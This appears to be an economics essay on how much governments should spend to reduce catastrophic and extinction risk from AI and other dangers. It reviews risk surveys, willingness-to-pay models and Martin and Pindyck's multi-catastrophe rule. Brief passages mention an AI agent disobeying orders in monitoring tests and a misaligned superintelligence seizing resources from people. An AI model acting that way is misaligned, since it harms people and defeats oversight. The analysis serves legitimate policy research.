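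Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, assume that reducing risk costs much less. They list measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that the US government could fund for less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect these measures to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, and their best guess is 0.5 points. On Jones's baseline curve, a cut of 0.1 points costs about a third of a year's US GDP, or $10 trillion, which is at least 25 times as much.

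At $10 million a life, lowering every American's chance of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth roughly $3.4 trillion, so society should pay $400 billion for it but not $10 trillion.

Neither price is based on measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that are, as far as anyone can tell, like ours, and find it plausible that the measures they propose would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Jones's ξ describes the effect of spending a year's entire output on one danger, which nobody has tried. In his simulations he drew its value uniformly between 0 and 0.99, which is a fair way to represent ignorance about ξ but adds no information about it.

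Researchers can measure intermediate results, such as how often a monitoring system catches an AI agent disobeying orders in a test, but estimating how much a better catch rate lowers the probability of extinction takes another guess. Lashkari (2025), in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that most proposals for lowering the risk also affect how AI develops. If a company delays a model for six months of tests, the delay costs far more than the laboratory time, but no safety budget includes the cost of the delay.

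The shape of Jones's curve matters as well as its height. The first $310 billion, or 1% of US GDP, removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk, so the curve includes no cheap opportunities at the start. Shulman and Thornley believe there are many, because the world has spent so little. They put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, which is probably out of date but still tiny compared with $310 billion.

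They also expect returns to fall steeply later, because measures against the same danger are substitutes, each reducing the value of the others. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping into the population and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

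With so little evidence, it helps to calculate how effective spending would have to be. Shulman and Thornley value a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe at $646 billion or more, and allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By those figures, the $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000. They don't say how much of their total reduction comes from the AI measures, but the reduction needed is small. A programme costing 1% of US GDP every year would have to reduce the risk by much more.

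### Where the probabilities come from

Jones's range of 0 to 2% for the risk is lower than many AI researchers' estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a 2023 survey question asking for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 researchers who answered this version, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The question had no time frame, and humanity could be disempowered without going extinct, so the answers can't be used directly as q₀. According to Jones, the median was either 5% or 10% across the survey's different wordings. Estimates also depend heavily on who answers, and people attending a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question.

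Estimates are more informative when the same panel is surveyed repeatedly and the questions specify dates and define the catastrophe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this happening by 2100 if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The corresponding estimates for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%.

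A catastrophe of this kind could kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to all of it, so a 10% chance of one gives each person a 1% to 10% chance of dying. In the corrected version of Jones's model, with everything else at baseline, optimal spending is zero at a 1% risk and about 15.8% of GDP a year at a 10% risk.

Superforecasters have tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes a four-stage, four-month tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list 0.38% as the superforecasters' estimate. But rewards for accuracy work badly for this question because nobody could collect them after an extinction. Growiec and Prettner relay the same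 warning about Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, including about 3 percentage points from AI.

Debate hasn't closed the gap between forecasters who are sceptical about AI risk and those who are worried about it. In the study reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the two groups looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds the most. They started about 20 percentage points apart, and neither moved much. One of the best questions they found should narrow the gap by about 1 point. Ministries will have to set several budgets before the experts agree.

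Individuals' estimates in Growiec and Prettner's list range from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun to more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

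Breaking extinction risk into steps makes an estimate look more solid than it is. Growiec and Prettner multiply the chances that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, that it takes over decisions, and that its goals either conflict with human welfare from the start or go wrong later. An agnostic who gives every step 50% gets an estimate of 19%, but would get 9% if the arrival of such AI were split into two steps at 50% each.

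The definition of a catastrophe can change the estimates even more. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. But losses above $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, and the FTC's high estimate of American fraud losses in a single year is nearly twice that.

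### Paying to remove the risk completely

Growiec and Prettner ask what share of consumption a planner acting for humanity would give up, every year forever, to be certain of avoiding extinction. This avoids the question of effectiveness. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up about 70% or more across all their growth and discount rates, and 87.5% in the central case, where growth is 30% a year after AI automates the economy and ρ is 3%. To remove a 1% immediate risk combined with a 1% risk of extinction 50 years later, the planner would still give up more than 10%.

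These answers assume η = 1, where their formula is short enough to work by hand. If p is the risk, g the growth rate and C₀ today's consumption as a multiple of the level at which life has no value, the share is

1 − e^(−p(ln C₀ + g/ρ))

Their results imply that ln C₀ is about 10.8. In the central case, g/ρ is 10, so the exponent is 0.1 × 20.8 = 2.08, which gives 87.5%.

The estimate is large partly because it includes explosive growth that never ends, which accounts for nearly half of the exponent. With growth at 1.75% a year, their figure for a world without an AI takeover, the share falls to 68%. The logarithm of 10.8 also implies that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need for life to be worth living. If the true multiple were 50 (an illustrative value), the share at 1.75% growth would be 36%. That is still very large for a 10% risk, but it is about half of the lowest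 figure they report.

Relative risk aversion (η) has an even stronger effect. Growiec and Prettner also calculate how large an immediate risk of extinction the planner would accept in exchange for the growth that AI brings. In the central case, the planner would accept a 45% risk at η = 1 and a 0.28% risk at η = 1.5. When η is above 1, utility approaches an upper limit as consumption grows, so no amount of growth makes up for a serious chance of extinction.

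Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". Their calculation shows that safety would be worth a great deal if it could be bought, but not that more spending would produce it. A planner with no effective project to fund should keep the money.

### Discounting and people not yet born

The time preference rate, ρ, is the rate at which a benefit loses value for each year that people wait for it. It matters moderately when the danger is close. For an immediate 10% risk with 30% growth, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 98% of consumption at ρ = 1% and 81% at ρ = 5%. For certain extinction a century away, the planner would give up practically all consumption at ρ = 1% but only 27% at ρ = 5%. At ρ = 0 the calculation breaks down, because a future without end has infinite value and any sacrifice looks worthwhile.

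Shulman and Thornley use a discount rate of 7%, the top of the 2% to 7% range used by US agencies. They also make other cautious assumptions, including that the government pays at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. With a discount rate of 3%, $11.8 million per life and their best guess of a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

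Shulman and Thornley think governments don't need longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, to justify spending on reducing extinction risk. In their view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify the most effective measures, because about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. The usual longtermist argument counts the loss of all the people who would never be born. Shulman and Thornley object that it would justify very heavy taxes on the living for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would remove any government that tried this. For goods that mainly help later generations, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild, they would count what citizens will pay out of moral conviction. At $5 per American, that comes to $1.65 billion a year.

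However, whether future people can be left out of the calculation depends on the price of safety. Jones's case of modest concern counts one future generation as large as the present one, with each life worth twice that of a 40-year-old today. After the correction for units, this raises the best spending on a 1% risk from nothing to about 5% of GDP a year. The measures are worth funding at Shulman and Thornley's price even if future people are not counted, but at Jones's price, spending on a risk as low as 1% is justified only if they are.

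### Objections

The $10 million figure holds only for small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. Multiplying it up to a 1% risk, which is a hundred times larger, can give impossible results. If a remaining life is worth 120 years of consumption, removing a 1% risk is worth 1.2 years of consumption, which is more than anyone could give up in a single year. Jones's utility function avoids this problem because each further dollar given up hurts more. At η = 2, the share w of consumption that a person would give up in a single year solves w/(1 − w) = 1.2, so w is about 55%. If the payment is spread over ten years, the share is about 11% a year, close to the 12% that multiplication gives. The objection to simple multiplication is therefore strong for a single huge payment but weak for a programme that lasts a decade.

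Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept a risk to their own lives more readily than the same risk to everyone, because in the first case their children survive. If so, the $10 million figure is too low for extinction. It also doesn't cover catastrophes that leave people alive but powerless or without work, which Lashkari also lists.

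Many readers will object that the probabilities are invented. Shulman and Thornley reply that a decision often requires only the judgement that a risk exceeds some low value. That reply works when a measure is cheap, but it can't support a figure like 15.8%, which changes whenever the inputs do. Lashkari points to ambiguity aversion, which leads a planner who distrusts the numbers to prepare for the worst plausible case. This is a reason to spend more if only the size of the danger is in doubt. If the effect of spending is also in doubt, the worst case may be a severe danger that money cannot reduce, and the cautious planner then saves the money.

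The model also includes only one decision, made at the start. Lashkari notes that people actually learn about the danger while adopting the technology, which favours starting with projects that produce information.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, objects that Jones and others assume a superintelligence with the wrong goals would do harm. A ruler who expects to stay in power takes only part of what people produce, so that they keep producing, and Thompson argues that a patient machine would do the same. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the machine nor escape to a rival, and the machine cares little about the future. The argument depends on people still producing something worth taking. In Growiec and Prettner's scenario, machines do every job better than people, so a machine that wanted the land and energy people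 use would lose little by taking them. Thompson's argument is therefore a reason to lower q₀, but hardly to zero.

### One risk at a time

In Jones's model, society can spend money only on lowering the risk of extinction or on ordinary consumption. He notes that other deadly risks could enter through the discount factor β, but the model includes no second danger that society could spend money to reduce. A ministry could therefore use the model to judge whether work on extinction risk is a better use of money than leaving it with taxpayers, but not whether that work is better than a fraud programme. Dividing a fixed sum between the two requires comparing what the next dollar would do in each.

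Both programmes may well be worth more than the private consumption they would replace. The FBI's warnings to fraud victims saved about $11 for each dollar spent, at the illustrative cost used earlier, and spending $10 billion on AI safety is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 1 in 65,000. A ministry with $100 million would learn from this that both are worth funding, but not how to divide the money between them. It also can't run Jones's calculation separately for each danger and add up the results, because each calculation assumes that society has its full income to spend, and paying to reduce the first danger leaves less for the second.

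## Deciding about several catastrophes together

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that the usual test, which compares a project's benefits with its costs, can fail when there is more than one danger. In one example, two catastrophes will strike on a known future date, and each will halve whatever people consume then. Society can prevent either one by giving up a share of its consumption both today and on that date.

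Suppose consumption today is 1, η is 2 and there is no discounting. Welfare is then −(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later), so values closer to zero are better.

| Catastrophes prevented | Later consumption | Welfare if prevention is free | Willingness to pay | Welfare if each costs 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | −5 | – | −5 |
| One | 1/2 | −3 | 40% | −4.62 |
| Both | 1 | −2 | 60% | −4.73 |

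Preventing one catastrophe for free raises welfare from −5 to −3. Giving up a share w of consumption in both periods then lowers welfare to −3/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40%. So society's willingness to pay (WTP) is 40% of consumption to prevent either catastrophe alone and, by the same steps, 60% to prevent both.

Each project costs 35%, and people would give up 40% to prevent either catastrophe on its own, so both projects pass the usual test. But society does best by preventing only one of the catastrophes, even though the two are identical. Someone who has already given up 40 of every 100 dollars to prevent the first would give up only another 20 to prevent the second, and the second project costs 35% of the remaining 60 dollars, which is 21 dollars.

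Society would also pay a third if it had only ever faced one catastrophe. The second project is therefore worth as much as it would be if the first danger had never existed.

### Benefits add and costs multiply

Martin and Pindyck's full model replaces the known date with random arrivals. Consumption grows at a rate g. Danger i arrives at a hazard λᵢ and each time leaves only a fraction zᵢ of consumption, permanently. The same danger can strike again. For η above 1, welfare over all future years comes to

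welfare = −1/((η − 1)G), where G = ρ + (η − 1)g − h₁ − h₂ − …

Each h measures how much one danger drags welfare down:

hᵢ = λᵢ × (average of zᵢ^(1−η) − 1)

Removing danger i raises G by hᵢ. To find the WTP, set welfare after removing the danger and paying w equal to welfare with the danger still there. This gives (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) = 1 + hᵢ/G. Martin and Pindyck then define the benefit and the cost of a project in units of utility, where τ is the permanent tax on consumption that would pay for it:

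B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

So Bᵢ = hᵢ/G, and the benefits of removing several dangers simply add up. Costs multiply, because each tax takes a share of what the previous taxes have left. Society should choose the set of projects with the highest score:

score = (1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

Doing nothing scores 1. At η = 2, an option that scores 1.2 is as good as 20% more consumption forever.

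As an illustration, take two dangers that each arrive once a century on average and halve consumption, with η = 2 and both g and ρ at 2%. Each h is 0.01 × (2 − 1) = 0.01, so G is 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02. Each B is 0.5, which corresponds to a WTP of 33%. Removing both has a B of 1 and a WTP of 50%. The Bs add up exactly, while the WTPs don't. (In the opening example even the Bs don't add up, because both catastrophes strike on the same day. In the full model they practically never coincide.)

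Suppose society is going to remove danger 1 anyway. Adding danger 2 raises the score only if (1 + B₁ + B₂)/(1 + K₂) is greater than 1 + B₁, which simplifies to

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

The right-hand side is the hurdle rate. If there is no other project, it equals 1 and the usual test applies. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, with η = 3, removing the first danger is worth 60% of consumption, while removing the second is worth 20% and costs 10%. The second project's ratio of benefit to cost is 2.4, but the hurdle rate is 6.25, so society should not remove the second danger.

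The cost of the first project isn't part of the hurdle for the second. Paying for the first makes everyone poorer, but the second tax and the losses from the second danger are both shares of consumption, so they shrink together. If the second project cost a fixed sum instead, it would take a larger share of what was left, and the first project's cost would matter. In the opening example, two projects that each cost 35% of the original consumption would leave people with 30%, and welfare would be −6.67, worse than preventing neither catastrophe.

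### Why a remaining danger makes the others more worth removing

Bᵢ is hᵢ divided by G, and every danger society leaves in place makes G smaller. Background risk therefore raises the value of removing any particular danger. In the illustration above, society would pay 33% to remove one of the two dangers, but only 25% if the other didn't exist.

An earlier catastrophe leaves people with less to lose in a later one, but each unit they lose matters more because they are poorer. A person who consumes 100 and loses half of it loses 50. If an earlier catastrophe has already cut their consumption to 50, losing half means losing only 25. At η = 2, where utility is −1/consumption, the fall from 100 to 50 lowers utility by 0.01 and the fall from 50 to 25 lowers it by 0.02. At η = 1, the two effects cancel exactly.

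When η is below 1, the first effect is stronger. The working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) gives an example with η = 0, where an extra dollar is worth the same to rich and poor. Society would pay 30% of consumption to prevent a future loss of 60%, but only 20% if another catastrophe was going to halve consumption anyway.

Efforts against two survivable catastrophes are substitutes when η is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The anti-fraud programme in the first section became more valuable as the chance of catastrophe fell. It was a complement because the catastrophe would have wiped out its benefits and because losses suffered by poorer survivors had no extra weight in the example.

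This also affects how a ministry should use published estimates. If a study estimates the value of removing one danger as if no others existed, its figure is too low for the first danger society removes but right for the last, when the others are gone.

### Shortcuts that fail

With logarithmic utility (η = 1), each project can be judged on its own. It adds ln((1 − τ)/(1 − w)) to the total whatever else society does, so it is worth funding exactly when w is greater than τ.

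Much therefore depends on η. Martin and Pindyck rely on research in finance and macroeconomics that puts η between 2 and 5. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, report that economists often consider values from 1 to 4 appropriate. They also cite a study of self-reported happiness that found a value just above 1. If that study is right, judging projects separately is nearly correct even for very large dangers.

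Martin and Pindyck show that, for higher values of η, funding the best single project and then repeatedly adding the next best can fail. In their example, η is 2. Removing danger A is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while removing B or C is worth 37.5% and costs 20% each.

| Dangers removed | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 1.33 |
| B (or C) | 1.28 |
| A and B (or A and C) | 1.39 |
| A, B and C | 1.37 |
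| B and C | 1.41 |

A planner who starts with A, the best single choice, adds B and then stops at 1.39, but the best set leaves A out. To be sure of finding the best set, the planner has to compare every possible one, which means 128 for seven dangers and over a million for twenty. A computer can do this in moments, but somebody has to estimate the cost and benefit of every project before the planner can decide on any of them.

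Two rules shorten the search for the best set of projects. The best set never includes a project that costs at least as much as it is worth on its own. If it includes a given project, it also includes any other project that is worth more and costs less.

Martin and Pindyck also drew random costs and benefits, up to 50% of consumption, for eight catastrophes. With η close to 1, society should remove all six that pass the usual test. At η = 3 it should remove three, at η = 4 two and at η = 5 only one. The worst catastrophe is in the best set at low values of η, drops out at 3 and is the only one in it at 5. In the working paper, they cut all the costs and benefits to a tenth, and the usual test then gave the right answer up to an η of about 2.2.

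Small dangers can also add up. Suppose there are a great many of them, and removing each one is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%. Each project is worthwhile on its own, but at η = 2 society should carry out only 17, by which point the taxes take about 23% of consumption. At η = 4 it should carry out only six.

Many small dangers can crowd out a large one. Suppose that η = 4 and that removing each small danger is worth 1% of consumption and costs 0.5%. By Martin and Pindyck's formula, removing a large danger at a cost of 5% must then be worth at least 8.7%, rather than just over 5%. If the small dangers cost only 0.25% each, it must be worth 15%. The formula assumes that society never runs out of small dangers to remove, which limits its use as an argument for spending on present harms, even though these are many and often cheap to reduce. Reaching the 8.7% threshold would take about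 34 small dangers, each worth 1% of consumption, and reaching the 15% threshold would take about 100. The middle estimate for AI fraud in the United States was about 0.03% of consumption. Ten harms of that size would raise the hurdle for a catastrophe project from 1 to about 1.003 at η = 2.

### Removing part of a danger

Most dangers cannot be removed completely. A programme might cut the hazard by a fraction p, as inspecting shipping containers would do for nuclear terrorism. Martin and Pindyck treat the part that the programme removes as a separate danger with hazard pλ. Removing this part has a benefit of p × B, so halving a hazard brings half the benefit of removing it when measured in utility, but more than half when measured in WTP. In the example above of two once-a-century dangers, WTP was 33% of consumption for removing one and would be 20% for halving its hazard.

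If society can choose p freely, how far it should reduce each danger depends on how costs rise. Martin and Pindyck consider a case in which each further cut in the hazard takes the same share of remaining consumption. Society should then remove each danger completely or leave it alone, with at most one danger partly reduced. The same hurdle applies to every danger, and it equals 1 plus the total benefit of everything society does.

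Even under this assumption, allowing partial removal can change which danger comes first. In one example, society should remove only the larger of two dangers if each project is all-or-nothing. If it can remove part of a danger, it should remove the smaller one completely and cut the hazard of the larger one by 37%.

They also find that society should do something about every danger if the first reductions in each risk cost almost nothing and the last ones are impossibly expensive. AI looks more like this case, because checking a model for the most obvious faults is cheap and proving it safe may be impossible. If costs rise in this way, funding only one kind of work is hard to justify.

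### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven dangers, using g = ρ = 2%. The average losses here are rounded.

| Danger | Hazard per year | Average loss | Cost of removal | WTP at η = 2 | WTP at η = 4 | Remove at η = 2? | Remove at η = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 2% | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | No | Yes |
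| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Yes | No |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Yes | No |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | No | No |

All seven projects pass the usual test at both values of η, but society should carry out only five at η = 2 and four at η = 4. Averting a climate catastrophe is worth about as much as averting bioterrorism at η = 2, but more than twice as much at η = 4, because a climate catastrophe is rare but severe and a high η gives severe losses much more weight. Society should avert all seven catastrophes only if both η and the time preference rate, ρ, are low.

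The data behind the table vary in quality. The figures for floods, storms and earthquakes come from records of 2,597 disasters in 196 countries. For the virus, Martin and Pindyck assumed an average death rate of 3.5%, based on the 1918 influenza, and treated it as a 17.5% fall in consumption. The 2% cost of preventing such a virus is their own best guess. They call the estimates "speculative and largely illustrative".

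Ignoring the rule and removing all seven catastrophes would lose society the equivalent of about 1% of consumption at η = 2 and about 2% at η = 4. At η = 2, the scores calculated from the published figures are 1.286 for the best five and 1.274 for all seven. The loss is a great deal of money, but following the usual test still achieves most of the gain over doing nothing.

### The rule applied to AI

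Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe that most people would survive, such as a long breakdown of payment and supply systems. Removing this danger is worth 20% of consumption and costs 5%, while removing present harms is worth 3% and costs 2.5%. These numbers are illustrative, and the 3% is about a hundred times the middle estimate for AI fraud. With η = 2, B is 0.25 and K is 0.0526 for the catastrophe, and B is 0.0309 and K is 0.0256 for present harms.

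| What society removes | Score if present harms cost 2.5% | Score if present harms cost 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Present harms only | 1.0052 | 1.0206 |
| The catastrophe only | 1.1875 | 1.1875 |
| Both | 1.1865 | 1.2047 |

Each project passes on its own. But once society has decided to remove the catastrophe, the hurdle for present harms is 1.25, and their ratio is only 1.21 if removing them costs 2.5%. If removing them costs 1%, the ratio is 3.1, and society should remove both.

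The hurdle changes the decision only for projects whose costs were already close to their benefits. Removing present harms is worthwhile at any cost below 3% of consumption on its own, but only below 2.4% if the catastrophe project is also done. If both values of w stay the same, the second limit would be 2.8% at η = 1.25 and 1.6% at η = 4. If removing present harms cost 2.5%, doing both projects would be a mistake, but it would lose less than a tenth of a percent of consumption. It would no longer be a mistake if removing present harms were worth 3.2% instead of 3%, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of present harms.

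Applying Martin and Pindyck's model to present harms is also a problem because each event in the model lowers consumption permanently. A flood that destroys 1% of the economy, for example, leaves it 1% smaller in every later year. Most fraud takes a share of each year's consumption without making the economy permanently smaller.

A steady loss of this kind is independent of the catastrophe, even when both are large. If fraud takes 3% of consumption every year, ending it raises consumption by the same proportion whether or not a catastrophe has struck. The benefits and costs therefore both multiply. If ending the fraud costs 2.5%, the score for removing both problems is 1.25 × 1.0309 × 0.95 × 0.975 = 1.194, which is higher than the score for removing only the catastrophe. The higher hurdle applies to present harms that do lasting damage across the economy, such as a wave of cyberattacks that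 drives firms out of business for good, and much less to a constant stream of scams.

### How large the spending has to be

No ministry can currently eliminate the risk of an AI catastrophe, for 5% of consumption or at any other price. A programme that removed 1% of the risk would have a B of 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. The hurdle for reducing present harms would then rise from 1 to 1.0025, and the most that reducing them could cost and still be worthwhile would fall from 3% of consumption to 2.99%.

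The hurdle depends on the value of the other projects, not their cost. At η = 2, raising the hurdle by 1% takes projects worth about 1% of consumption, or about $210 billion a year in the United States. At η = 4, it takes about a third of that. A ministry with $100 million controls about 0.0005% of US consumption. Even if its catastrophe projects were worth a hundred times their cost, they would raise the hurdle for its fraud hotline to only 1.0005.

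The answer is similar for Shulman and Thornley's much larger package, which they value at $646 billion or more. That lump sum is equivalent to between 0.1% and 0.2% of US consumption every year, depending on the discount rate. If that value came from preventing a catastrophe of the kind in this model, it would raise the hurdle to at most about 1.002.

Dietz and Hepburn reach a similar conclusion about a different error. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis values every dollar of benefit equally, although the last dollar is worth less to people whom the project has made richer. Under logarithmic utility, a single benefit equal to 10% of consumption looks about 5% more valuable than it really is. For a benefit of 0.1% of consumption the error is about 0.05%. (Martin and Pindyck's finding that the usual test works at η = 1 doesn't contradict this, because WTP already allows for the falling value of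 money.)

Whether a project counts as large depends on the size of the economy that pays for it. Dietz and Hepburn include among their examples a hydroelectric dam in Laos, where the economy is small enough for one project to noticeably change national income. In a country that consumes, say, $10 billion a year, $100 million is 1% of consumption, so the government should consider its large projects together.

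Rich countries could reach that scale as well. If a survivable AI catastrophe justified spending 1% of GDP a year and the benefit was worth 5% of consumption, the hurdle for other projects would be about 1.05. This would rule out only projects that barely cover their costs.

Efforts against other large dangers raise the hurdle much more. If society carried out the best five projects in the seven-catastrophe table at η = 2, the hurdle for any further project would be about 1.45. But that hurdle would apply equally to AI projects against catastrophes and to those against present harms with lasting effects, so it is a reason to spend less on both.

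For a ministry with $100 million, the projects on its two lists are therefore almost independent in this model's sense. Funding a test of AI agents, for example, doesn't noticeably lower the value of a fraud hotline. The projects still compete for the same money, so the ministry should compare them by what each dollar achieves.

### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that the hazard rate λ of each catastrophe is known. For nuclear terrorism, Martin and Pindyck found one estimate that implied a hazard of 7% a year and others that implied 0.5%, and used a rounded average of 4%. At 0.5%, their formula with η = 2 implies that removing the danger would be worth only about 1.1% of consumption. Removing it costs 3%, so it would fail even the usual cost-benefit test. Estimates of the hazard from AI vary far more widely, so a ministry has more to gain from improving them than from calculating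 the hurdle more precisely.

Uncertainty about how likely a hazard is also changes the value of removing it. In another illustrative example, a single hazard halves consumption each time it occurs, η = 2, and g and ρ are both 2%. If the hazard's rate is known to be 1% a year, removing it is worth 25% of consumption. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the average is still 1%, but removing the hazard is worth 33%. The worse possibility counts for more because repeated losses leave people very poor. With several uncertain hazards, the benefits no longer add up exactly, so the rule becomes an approximation.

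The model has no finite answer if catastrophes are too frequent or too severe. According to the working paper, with η = 2 and the same g and ρ, a danger with an average loss of 40% must arrive at a rate below 2% a year for the answer to be finite. At 1% a year, removing it is worth half of all consumption. As the rate approaches 2%, society would give up nearly all consumption to remove it. Anyone who enters a pessimistic estimate for AI will get an enormous WTP, much of it due to how the model treats the very worst losses.

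Some AI catastrophes might happen only once even if people survive them, whereas a virus can return. For example, if a few people used AI to take permanent control of a country, they couldn't take control of it again. Martin and Pindyck's working paper compares the two cases for a danger with a hazard of 2% a year and an average loss of 25%, at η = 2. Removing the danger is worth 25% of consumption if it can recur and 14.3% if it can't. At a hazard of 4% a year, the figures are 50% and 20%. The main model assumes that catastrophes can recur, so it overvalues removing dangers that can strike only once.

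**Permanent taxes.** In the model, a permanent tax funds each project. This suits the monitoring of AI systems, which protects people only while it continues, but not research that solves a problem once. With the same g and ρ and η = 2, and ignoring other dangers, a one-year tax of 5% is about as burdensome as a permanent tax of 0.2%. Treating one-off research as a permanent expense would therefore overstate its cost by a factor of about 25.

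Some safety measures, such as a rule that delays new AI systems, may slow economic growth rather than take a fixed share of consumption. Martin and Pindyck note that if costs and benefits both change the growth rate, the projects become independent and the usual test is correct. They consider this a less reasonable way to model costs, but it suits a general slowdown of AI development better than the dams and vaccines they had in mind. The case for a slowdown may therefore depend less on what else society is doing than the case for a large spending programme does.

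**Separate dangers.** The basic rule assumes that a project against one danger doesn't change the hazards from the others. Martin and Pindyck can count two dangers as one when a single project removes both, and Tsur and Zemel, in *Coping with Multiple Catastrophic Threats*, study hazards that fall gradually as efforts to reduce them accumulate. If reducing fraud also made a catastrophe less likely, for example by preserving trust in public institutions, a fraud programme could be worth more than its own B suggests.

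Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into lost consumption, counting the death of 1% of the population as at least a 5% fall in consumption for everyone. This conversion works only if most people live. In their model, background risk raises the value of other projects because the survivors of a catastrophe are poorer and need each dollar more. That effect doesn't apply to extinction, because no one survives.

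## When one of the dangers is extinction

Martin and Pindyck's model breaks down if extinction is added in the obvious way, as a 100% loss of consumption. A danger that leaves people a fraction z of their consumption lowers welfare by h = λ × (z^(1−η) − 1). At η = 2, h is 9λ for a 90% loss, 99λ for a 99% loss, and infinite for a total loss. Expected utility is then minus infinity whether the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion, so we can't use the model to determine which is better.

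The calculation gives implausible results well before the loss is total. With growth and ρ both at 2%, it implies that society would give up everything to prevent an event that happens once in a million years on average and leaves people with 1/40,000 of their previous consumption.

Utility at η = 2 is −1/consumption, which has no lower bound. Utility does have a lower bound when η is below 1, but most of the evidence puts η higher. Economists usually deal with this by adding a constant b, so that utility becomes b − 1/consumption, and giving death a utility of zero. The constant determines how much better it is to be alive than dead, and the analyst has to get its value from another source.

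In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) measure how bad death is using the value of a statistical life, which most studies put at 3 to 10 times what a person consumes in a lifetime. They use 7. At η = 2, the utility of consumption c is −1/c, with c starting at 1. Dying is as bad as losing 87.5% of one's consumption, which lowers utility by 7, from −1 to −8. A pandemic that killed 5% of the population, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza in Europe and the United States, would be as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption.

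They then consider pandemics, which arrive every 50 years on average and kill about 4% of people, alongside economic collapses, which arrive about every 13 years and cut consumption by an average of 12%. At η = 3, society's willingness to pay (WTP) to eliminate pandemics is around 10% of consumption, or 18% with more frequent pandemics and a harsher pattern of collapses. Background risk accounts for a good part of this, since by their formula the 10% would be only about 6% if the economy never collapsed. Efforts against two survivable dangers are therefore still substitutes, even when one of the dangers kills people.

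Martin and Pindyck warn that a value of 7 may be too high when many people could die. That value implies the US population is worth about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the present value of 40 years of US output. But even with a value of 2 or 3, the willingness to pay to avert pandemics is 4% to 9% of consumption.

This model suits a disease that someone designs with AI's help and that most people survive, but not the death of everyone. If we enter a death rate of 100% anyway, with η = 2, extinction comes out as bad as an 87.5% fall in consumption. For Americans, who consume about $56,000 a year on average, that would mean living on $7,000. Billions of people live on less, and almost all of them would think it mattered if humanity ended.

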